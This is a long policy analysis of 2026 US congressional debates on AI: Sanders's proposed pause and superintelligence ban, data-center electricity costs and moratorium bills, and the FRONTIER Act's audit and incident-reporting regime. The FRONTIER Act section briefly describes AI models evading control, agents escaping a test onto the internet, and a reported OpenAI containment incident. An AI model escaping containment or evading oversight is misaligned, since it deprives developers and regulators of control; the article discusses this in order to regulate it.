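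Given the wording of the question, criticizing Sanders would have sounded like support for machines that humans cannot control, and nobody running for president wants to be quoted saying that. The lack of criticism is therefore poor evidence that the contenders sympathized with him. The lack of support is more informative, because Sanders's sentence was easy to agree with. It was addressed to company executives, not to Congress, and agreeing would not have committed anyone to a particular law. Even so, nearly 20 ambitious politicians, including the two most left-wing, did not endorse it.

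There are several plausible reasons. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, speculated to Axios that the contenders were waiting for the midterm results, and he thought the party was being "overly cautious". They may also have feared campaign spending against them. In June, Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include Brockman of OpenAI, had spent more than $4 million with its affiliates against Alex Bores, a New York candidate. Bores had not proposed a halt, but he had written a state bill that originally required outside safety reviews before companies released new models. A contender who saw that spending could reasonably expect to face more of it for backing Sanders. Some may also not have made up their minds about a question that few politicians had faced before.

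Sanders was also early to back a moratorium on data centers. He was the first member of Congress to do so, in late 2025, and most Democrats who were asked about it at the time said no. By August 2026, candidates in both parties were proposing state-level pauses of their own. A position can go from eccentric to ordinary in under a year, but I don't expect support for a pause on AI development to spread the same way. People can see data centers and think they raise their power bills, but they can't see a training run, and any harm it does comes later, if at all.

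### From September to December

The contenders said more about AI in September, after the employees' warnings about their own companies. Cappelletti describes possible candidates rushing out proposals to show that they took AI seriously. Newsom, who had not answered Axios a month earlier, signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Maryland governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI on 22 September. The next day Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. These were real moves toward regulation, but not toward a pause or a ban. Newsom's order, for example, only makes sense if the companies keep building models.

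El-Sayed went further, moving from ordinary regulation to a pause. In June, when he was one of three main candidates for the Democratic nomination in Michigan, his AI agenda was about how data centers might affect electricity costs, grid reliability and tap water. One of his rivals, Mallory McMorrow, had a more detailed plan that included reviews of frontier models before release. She told Transformer that calls for a moratorium were "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated", given what she called a global arms race. In July El-Sayed's campaign proposed a federal regulator for AI modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them.

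In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". El-Sayed responded the next day with a video saying that his July plan did not go far enough and that he now backed a pause, Common Dreams reported in *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*. He said development was moving faster than anyone could put safeguards in place.

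Someone who already wants an AI regulator could support a pause as well by accepting only one more claim, that companies might build something dangerous while the government is still hiring staff. The Sanders–Casar bill includes both, with the pause lasting until the regulator is ready. Many Democrats already want outside testing of advanced models, so another serious incident could persuade some of them to support a pause too. McMorrow's objection would still apply, though. She also wanted testing, but opposed a moratorium because of foreign competition, which a domestic incident would not remove.

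El-Sayed's victory is weak evidence that supporting a pause wins votes. He endorsed one only after securing the nomination, so primary voters did not choose him for it. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers, so voters angry about AI had a reason to consider either man. Democrats also did well almost everywhere. The result does suggest that a candidate can support a pause in a competitive state and still win, which the contenders could not have known in August.

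Slotkin's announcement on 7 December may matter more inside the party, because she is a former CIA analyst with a moderate record and is not an ally of Sanders on most issues. In an interview with Time, she called for an immediate pause on advanced model development and data-center construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her plan also includes limits on chip exports to China and an AI Bill of Rights (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). The chip limits partly answer McMorrow's worry, because they are meant to slow China while American companies wait.

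Newsweek quotes Slotkin comparing AI to nuclear technology, which she said the country had managed by "putting left and right limits around it". This argument differs from Sanders's attacks on "Big Tech oligarchs" and may persuade Democrats who care more about national security than about corporate power. In her post *Now is the moment for action* (2026), Slotkin asked for "real guardrails" immediately, "Not in a year or two." Her colleagues could follow her in supporting a pause without accepting a permanent ban on superintelligence.

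In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and asked colleagues both to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. Only two of the other 55 senators in the incoming majority, Slotkin and El-Sayed, have clearly joined his call for a pause, so Gioino overstates his support in writing that he will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. Sanders made a more modest claim to CNN, that in the Senate "people are beginning to wake up."

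### Why polls on slowing AI do not measure support for the bill

Voters are much more willing than politicians to say AI should slow down. In a September poll by the survey firm Verasight, 63% favored slowing AI development and 5% favored accelerating it. A Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies. In a Politico poll, about two in three respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to Giella in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

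These figures show that the public is not demanding faster progress, but they don't show that 63% of the public supports the ban, because "slowing" can mean anything from a few weeks of extra testing to a complete stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, would presumably tell a pollster that AI should slow down, since he wants companies in democracies to "pace the frontier" under strong regulation. But Newsweek reports that he would accept a full pause only if it were verifiable and "truly global", with China included.

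A short question about speed also leaves out the bill's specific terms. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text and section-by-section summary, which are more exact than the sponsors' short summary. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice that many. The pause would therefore stop work on models far weaker than the best ones now on sale, as well as on the next generation. After the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department.

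Stan's account of the permanent ban is more favorable to the sponsors. Stan describes the text as banning systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, a higher bar than the short summary's "match or exceed." If that description is accurate, the argument that the ban would already outlaw current models is considerably weaker.

Some people who favor slowing down would support all of this once they heard it, but others would object to the 20-year prison sentences, a new Cabinet department, or stopping while China continues. A useful poll would describe those terms, give the main argument on each side, and ask again. It would also ask separately about AI development and data centers, since many respondents may think of data centers when they hear about slowing AI. According to Giella, Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, but a person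 could hold that view and still welcome better chatbots every year.

Democratic and Republican voters differ less on AI than one would expect from the debate in Washington. A Democratic member who supports some form of slowdown runs little risk with either party's voters, because majorities in both want stricter regulation of AI. But that also leaves the member free to choose the mildest form. Mandatory testing would probably slow the release of new models somewhat, and a Democrat who votes for it can tell most of the 63% that they got what they asked for.

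## Data-center electricity costs and the proposed moratorium

Congress acted on one of the Democrats' AI priorities before they took control. Schumer said on 5 November that protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers was among his priorities for 2027, Claims Journal reported. On 3 December, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), as the White House announced in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Most of the law speeds up federal approval of energy projects, but one part directs regulators to make large data centers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Schumer voted for the law, but most Democrats voted against it.

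Democrats still have plenty to argue about because the law mainly addresses one of the two ways data centers raise other people's electricity bills.

### How a data center raises other customers' bills

The average data center proposed in 2024 would draw 300 megawatts, enough for about 240,000 homes (Office of Rep. Paul Tonko, *Protecting Consumers from Rising Energy Prices*, 2026). Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expects that share to reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028 (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The growth is much more concentrated than these national figures show. In North Carolina, Duke Energy projects that data centers and other very large customers will account for more than 80% of its new demand (Greenwood, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, 2026).

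Data centers raise other customers' bills partly through the wholesale market, where power plants sell to the utilities that supply homes. In much of the country, a grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough electricity, and every plant receives the price of the last offer accepted. When a data center adds to demand, the operator has to accept a more expensive offer. That raises the price of all the electricity in the market, so families pay more even if they use no more than they did last year.

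Some regions also have a capacity market, in which the grid operator pays plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, buys capacity this way, so a forecast of new data centers can raise the price before anyone has built them. PJM's capacity price went from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. High prices should eventually attract new plants, but a gas plant usually takes longer to build than a data center.

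Data centers can also raise household bills through the cost of new grid equipment. A utility that builds a line or a substation recovers the cost from its customers over several decades, along with a return for its investors. If it builds a line for one data center but spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for part of that data center's connection.

Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and substations to serve one 300-megawatt data center, and financing, maintenance and taxes come to $72 million a year. The utility's million households use 40% of its electricity, the data center uses 10%, and other businesses use the remaining half.

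| Who pays the $72 million a year | Everyone shares the cost by use | The data center pays for its own upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $28.8 million ($28.80 each) | nothing |
| Other businesses | $36 million | nothing |
| Data center | $7.2 million | $72 million |

Making the data center pay raises its electricity cost by about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be a large increase for most factories, but an AI data center of this size can cost more than $10 billion including chips, so the owner could probably absorb it. The remaining risk is that the data center closes early. If it shut after ten years and the contract had no exit fee, the other customers would have to pay the whole $72 million, and each household would pay $32 a year for a line it doesn't need.

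A household in this example uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. If the data center also raised the wholesale price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the household would pay another $53 a year, nearly twice its share of the cost of the new lines. Charging the data center for the lines would not prevent this increase.

### How much of the recent increase is due to data centers

There is no good national figure for how much data centers add to electricity costs. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) includes the two figures that politicians and journalists quote most often. Bloomberg found that wholesale prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years, and researchers at Cornell found that operators pay only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth.

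The 267% increase is the largest Bloomberg found, and it refers to wholesale prices, which are only part of a household's bill. Bloomberg published the analysis in 2025, so the five years began in 2020, when the pandemic had made electricity unusually cheap. The Cornell figure is more useful for the dispute in Congress because it implies that other customers cover more than 60% of those costs, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical bill those costs make up.

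The best evidence that data centers have a large effect on electricity costs comes from PJM. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and forecast data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers would pay for capacity in the year from June 2025. The estimate covers only one region and one part of the bill, but it represents a large share of a sudden increase.

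However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growth in a state's electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to reduce its average retail price. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer who helps pay them leaves less for everyone else to pay. The researchers gave more weight to the cost of replacing old equipment, storms and wildfires, and natural gas prices as causes of price increases.

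These findings are compatible because a new data center can lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare power plants and lines, but raises them where the grid is already short. PJM is short, and the Berkeley data end before most of the increase in its capacity prices reached customers. Data centers are therefore probably a major cause of higher bills in PJM and a modest one in many other places, though this could change quickly if demand grows as the Energy Department expects.

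### What Washington controls and what the states control

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale markets and transmission between states. The states regulate what households and businesses pay, the local wires, and most decisions about which plants to build. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority over rates.

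In the example above, FERC would decide how to divide the cost of a large interstate line among utilities. A state commission would then decide how each utility divides its share among households, factories and data centers. Even a good federal rule on transmission might not help a household if its state commission didn't pass on the savings.

FERC had started work on this before the new law. In June it ordered grid operators to show that they could stop utilities and AI companies from shifting infrastructure costs to ordinary ratepayers (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026, *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*). Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order to PJM did not address who would pay for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). A utility can easily identify the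 short line that connects a data center to the grid, but the cost of network upgrades is harder to assign because a bigger line a hundred miles away may serve both the data center and a growing suburb.

In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power during shortages to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. It did so because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to discriminate among customers (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed instead to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, while other grid operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

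Congress could amend the Federal Power Act to give FERC power over what data centers pay at retail, though state regulators would fight that. It can't order the states to adopt a federal policy, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution forbids this. Since 1978 Congress has instead required state commissions to consider certain policies, which they can then reject.

### What the December law does

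BAAJA acts on the federal side of this division. It requires large computing customers, including cryptocurrency miners, to pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, and gives FERC 90 days to propose rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The proposal is therefore due in early March 2027. Utilities must report their sales to data centers separately, and states may use the revenue to cut rates for existing customers, Edwards reports.

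A data center can pay less for transmission if it accepts "non-firm" service, which lets the grid operator cut its supply when lines are full (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). This is sensible because utilities build lines for the few hottest and coldest days of the year, and a customer who will switch off on those days needs less new equipment.

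The law's effect depends largely on how FERC interprets the word "assigned". The law will change little if data centers must pay only for their own connecting lines, but it could change a good deal if they must also pay a fair share of the cost of network upgrades. Democrats will control the committees that oversee FERC by the time it publishes its proposal, so they can at least question the commissioners about it.

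Sen. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of the law's two Democratic sponsors, expects it to make data centers "pay their fair share". His office cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centers could contribute $55 billion to transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old policy. The increase averages about $3.5 billion a year. Households use a little under 40% of US electricity, so if the savings were divided according to use, the average household would save about $10 a year. People near large clusters of data centers would save more, but most people would not notice. The annual national saving is well under half the capacity costs that PJM's monitor attributed to data centers in one year.

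Analysts at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy identified the same gap. They concluded that the law does nothing about rising wholesale prices for energy and capacity, which they consider one of the main reasons households near data centers pay more in markets such as PJM. Jones (2026), who opposes the law, quotes them in *This Is Chuck Schumer's Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill*, but the quoted passage is more balanced than her headline. The analysts also say that new plants and lines could plausibly make power cheaper. However, the savings could take years to arrive, and customers may start paying for construction before then.

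The votes on the permitting bill are weak evidence of what Democrats think data centers should pay. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favor. The House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against (CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026)). House Democratic leaders objected that it "guts the National Environmental Policy Act", weakens tribal sovereignty and limits court review, but none of these objections concerns who pays for transmission.

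Some Democrats thought they could get a better bill by waiting. Oregon's senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, argued that the party should use its stronger position in 2027 to support clean energy and restrict fossil fuels, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). They also tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands. Republicans blocked votes on a range of amendments, and the bill passed with no amendments from rank-and-file senators.

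Others feared that faster permits would bring more data centers. After Trump signed the law, Sen. Tim Kaine and people in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers are already densely packed, raised concerns about further growth and utility costs (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*). Faster permits could raise or lower electricity prices. A new power plant lowers prices if it serves everyone, but has much less effect if another data center takes all its output.

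### The pledge and the stronger bills

Before BAAJA, the White House relied on a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which it asked technology companies to pay for the power and grid equipment that their data centers need. A company that breaks the pledge may suffer bad publicity, but a household can't use the pledge to dispute a bill. In October, the Energy Department went beyond the pledge by urging better tracking of whether planned projects go ahead, shrink or disappear, which it said could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

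Republicans tried to put the pledge's principles into law with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed the House 417–3 in September. Senate Democrats blocked it on 30 September (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026)). According to Latitude Media, an energy news site, the bill would have had state commissions consider making customers with loads of 100 megawatts or more pay for the generation, transmission and local wires they need. Schumer called the bill "toothless" because states could have declined.

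Schumer had another reason to oppose the bill. Davidson (2026) reported in *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation* that Sen. Jon Husted of Ohio was championing it during his race against Sherrod Brown, and that Democrats suspected Republicans wanted to help Husted. Both explanations are probably true. Almost every House Democrat had just voted for the bill, which is evidence against the view that it was a fraud, but Schumer was right that it would not have forced any state to change its rates.

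He said that Democrats wanted the stronger bills from Heinrich and from Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen's bill is the Power for the People Act, which Tonko introduced in the House. When Axios asked about a halt to AI in August, the offices of Van Hollen and Booker pointed to a bill that was almost certainly this one. Both senators voted against advancing BAAJA in November, although it, like their bill, aims to make data centers pay for transmission.

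The *Power for the People Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. FERC would have to make them pay for the local transmission upgrades they require. Grid operators would have to put data centers in a separate connection queue and move up those that bring new generation and batteries, limit pollution and create good jobs. Data centers could also sign agreements under which the grid operator cuts their supply before anyone else's. The bill encourages states to create a separate rate class for data centers.

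The queue is the most valuable part because it addresses the wholesale price of electricity as well as the cost of the wires. A data center that brings its own supply adds little or nothing to the shortage, and one that agrees to shut down at peak demand reduces the capacity that the grid operator has to buy. The queue's weakness is that it only sets the order of connection, so a developer with no new generation would wait longer but might still connect eventually and raise the price then.

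Hawley and Blumenthal's rival bipartisan bill, the GRID Act, is much blunter. It would bar new data centers of at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid, Edwards writes in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (2026). They would need their own off-grid power, and existing sites would have ten years to switch, according to Energy Central's *Senators introduce first bipartisan effort to curb utility bill hikes*.

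| Bill | Smallest data center covered | Who acts | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the People Act (Van Hollen, Tonko) | over 50 MW | FERC, with states encouraged to follow | Pay for transmission; priority for those who bring their own supply |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | 150 MW | FERC | Pay for transmission |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (Husted) | 100 MW | State commissions | States consider charging for plants and wires |
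| GRID Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | 20 MW | Federal ban on new connections | Data centers supply their own power off the grid |

The GRID Act would protect households from new data centers most completely, since an off-grid data center doesn't bid for power or need a utility's lines. But it gives up the benefit found in the Berkeley data, because off-grid data centers don't help pay for the existing grid. Most would also probably burn natural gas and compete for fuel with the plants that serve everyone else, so households could still bear some of the cost through higher gas prices. Van Hollen's approach looks better if regulators are strict about what counts as new supply.

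BAAJA includes the main idea of Heinrich's bill, so there is less reason to reintroduce his. A bipartisan bill may be possible in the House, where Democrat Josh Riley of New York and Republican Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey introduced the FAIR Data Act. It would also require technology companies to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need (Office of Rep. Josh Riley). Tonko has said it would be "a mistake for Congress not to do more" than the Ratepayer Protection Act (E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*).

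### The Data Center Moratorium Act

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026, would immediately halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. Existing centers could keep running. The halt would last until strong national safeguards were in place, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

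The safeguards would have to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", that workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, and that AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. These conditions are extremely demanding. Congress has argued for decades about how to share economic gains with workers, and a single AI law is unlikely to settle the question. The price condition is also hard to meet if read literally, since almost any large customer can raise the wholesale price a little. A moratorium on these terms could easily last for years, and opponents would be right to treat it as indefinite.

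The bill would also ban exports of American AI computing equipment to any country without comparable protections for safety, workers and the environment. Few countries, if any, have all three, so the ban could cover most of the world, including allies. Sanders's office presents it as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI or eliminate jobs. The ban would also make it harder for companies to move their data centers abroad during the halt, because most data centers depend on American-designed chips.

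Sanders's office calls the bill a pause on AI development, but it would slow AI only indirectly, as companies gradually ran short of computing power.

The bill has 15 House sponsors. The environmental group Food & Water Watch worked closely with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez on it, according to E&E News. Slotkin has separately called for an immediate pause on data-center construction. Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who has supported a moratorium, may matter more than any of them because he is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles electricity legislation. If he becomes its chair, he could give the bill a hearing, which it never had under the Republicans. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but told Edwards it was "unclear how much steam it will gain".

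### Local bans, ballot measures and polls

States and towns have moved faster than Congress. By March, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Sanders's office. Gioino reports that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, froze permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year, and that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted new grid connections pending an audit.

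Local halts are often short and aimed at a particular project. In Socorro County, New Mexico, a foreign company withdrew its proposal after Rep. Gabe Vasquez publicly opposed it. The county commissioners then voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium to allow time to write rules (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez). A one-year pause to write a zoning code is much easier to end than the federal moratorium would be, because the county has a specific task to finish.

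On 3 November, 41 measures about data centers appeared on ballots in ten states, including California, Florida, Illinois and New Jersey. Voters backed some form of restriction or ban in 40 of them. These votes were not a random sample of the country, because people organize ballot measures where they are already angry about a project.

Gallup's polling reflects national opinion better than the ballot measures do. Gioino reports that in March, Gallup found 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. But both the poll and the ballot measures concern local building, so neither shows how much support there is for a national halt.

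### The economic case for and against building

Supporters of new data centers point to construction jobs, tax revenue and private investment. Building-trades unions see the projects as a source of well-paid work, which makes a moratorium awkward for a party that depends on union support. Tonko begins his fact sheet by crediting data centers with good construction, energy and maintenance jobs, even though its purpose is to make them pay more.

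The usual reply is that the jobs don't last. A large site can employ thousands of people for a few years, but a finished data center needs very few workers for its size. Electricians and ironworkers can fairly answer that all construction jobs are temporary and that they need a steady supply of projects. A one-year halt would delay that work, while an indefinite halt would eliminate much of it.

Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centers in some places than in others. They fund a large part of Loudoun County's budget and add few children to its schools. But many states exempt data-center equipment, which makes up most of a center's cost, from sales tax. Lauren Bridges, who studies data centers at the University of Virginia, told Edwards that Democrats might remove or revise tax incentives or tax the sites directly. These changes would give the public a larger share of the money without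 stopping construction.

Tim Profeta of Duke University sees the investment as a chance to pay for clean energy and a stronger grid. This could well happen under rules like Van Hollen's, which reward developers for bringing new supply. That is much less likely if a utility can charge its other customers for the upgrades, because the developer then has little reason to economize.

Opponents of a moratorium also argue that the projects would go elsewhere. Heinrich says it would "push them to the places with the lowest standards", according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, and he thinks the communities least able to resist would get the data centers. This is a strong objection to a town's ban and a fairly strong one to a state's. It is much weaker against the Sanders bill, which would apply in every state at once and restrict the export of chips. A national moratorium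 would address the problem Heinrich describes, as would the national minimum standard he prefers.

Unlike BAAJA, a moratorium would relieve the pressure on wholesale and capacity prices by stopping new demand. In PJM, that could save households more than the transmission provision would. But Van Hollen's queue could achieve much of the same result while construction continued. A Democrat who cares only about power bills should therefore prefer his bill, perhaps with a firm requirement that the largest data centers provide their own power. The moratorium makes more sense for people who also want to slow AI down.

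## The FRONTIER Act and independent audits of AI developers

Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill behind the Democrats' plan to require independent tests of the most advanced AI. It would let companies keep building more capable models, but the largest developers would have to publish their safety rules and let government-licensed auditors judge whether those rules were good enough. Trahan wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Early opposition focused more on state laws than on audits.

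### The June draft and the state laws

The two sponsors first released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It was 269 pages long, and its subjects included job training, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its central part would have required frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, to report serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers. It would also have required them to undergo audits by independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the government.

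In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan's office acknowledged that this would displace a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Federal rules would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

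House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Preemption was the main problem. It was hard to see why California should give up its law requiring summaries of training data for a federal safety bill, since those summaries have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Preemption also divided Republicans, and Rep. Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

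Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill kept the June draft's provisions on frontier models but narrowed its preemption clause. It would bar states from making their own rules on what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, on outside audits of how they manage those risks, and on incident reports. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and California's training-data law would probably survive. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

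The new clause is narrower but permanent, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. The new clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties would start six months to a year later, and some later still. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill but asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*). This change would be easy to make, and without it Congress could suspend three working state laws for a year or more before the federal replacements took effect.

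The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. But the clause only bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue in court that a law it passed before the federal one isn't new.

### Which developers the bill covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

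| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register |
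| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment |

The computing threshold is ten times the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. It includes the computing a company uses to improve a model after the first training run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by doing a small first run and adding more computing later.

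The revenue tests leave a more serious gap. A start-up that raised $15 billion from investors, trained an extremely capable model and sold nothing would not even count as "large", and it would need no safety framework or auditor. If it kept the model to itself, its only real duty would be to report incidents. Revenue is a reasonable way to spare small businesses, but the spending test already does that, since small businesses don't spend $1 billion on AI.

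The official who runs the system could raise the thresholds but not lower them, presumably because the sponsors wanted to keep ordinary companies out as computing gets cheaper. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may take far fewer in a few years. Congress would then have to amend the law to cover such models again.

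### One model from training to release

Suppose a company has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI over three years. It starts training a model in January 2030, when all of the bill's duties are in force.

The company has already registered with the Commerce Department and published its framework. The framework describes which abilities the company would regard as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to use or release the model. The company sets these danger levels itself, within minimum requirements that the government writes.

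The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Even severe mass unemployment would not meet this definition.

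In March the training run ends and the company's engineers begin to use the model in their own work. Under the bill, the company must also send the government a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The verification organization can demand unredacted records, access to the company's systems and interviews with staff. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, praised the bill for letting outsiders see what AI companies do with unreleased models.

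Under the FRONTIER Act, if some of a model's agents escaped a test and got onto the internet, the company would have 72 hours to report this to the government as a loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. It would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement if someone's life was in immediate danger. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in July that the OpenAI break-in was just the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). But the 72 hours start only when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its own. The July text has no specific rule on how securely a company must contain a model during tests. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, another cosponsor,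 wanted to add one.

In May the company releases the model to the public. It must publish a report on the model at the same time, including the results of its risk assessments, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to release it. The annual compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The verification organization has the more important job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, but it only has to report every six months, regardless of release dates. If it last reported in February, the public could be using the new model for three months before the next report is due. A diligent organization would examine the model sooner, and if it decided that the model invalidated an earlier favorable finding, it would have seven days to report that.

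The government itself would never have to test the model. Other proposals give it a larger role, including the SAFE AI Act, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### What happens when an auditor finds an unacceptable risk

Verification organizations would judge each developer by whether its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test sets no upper limit on the risk. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits a year and sees a 2% yearly chance that it causes a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion a year, so the model passes, though many people would not accept that chance of disaster. If another auditor put the chance at 6%, the expected loss would be $120 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently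 estimate these probabilities to within a factor of three, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

With no fixed federal safety standard, each verification organization would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license, and the government would decide whether they were adequate. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes this kind of auditing, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write the right rules into law. He is probably right about detailed technical tests, which would soon be out of date. But Congress could still set a maximum acceptable risk, or list abilities that no company may release without particular safeguards, and leave auditors to work out how to measure them.

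Suppose the verification organization reports on 1 August that the company's safeguards are inadequate. It must send the report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company has until 15 August to explain what it will do, and the organization then has a week to judge whether the plan is good enough. By 31 August the company must send the government the main findings and publish a redacted version of the report.

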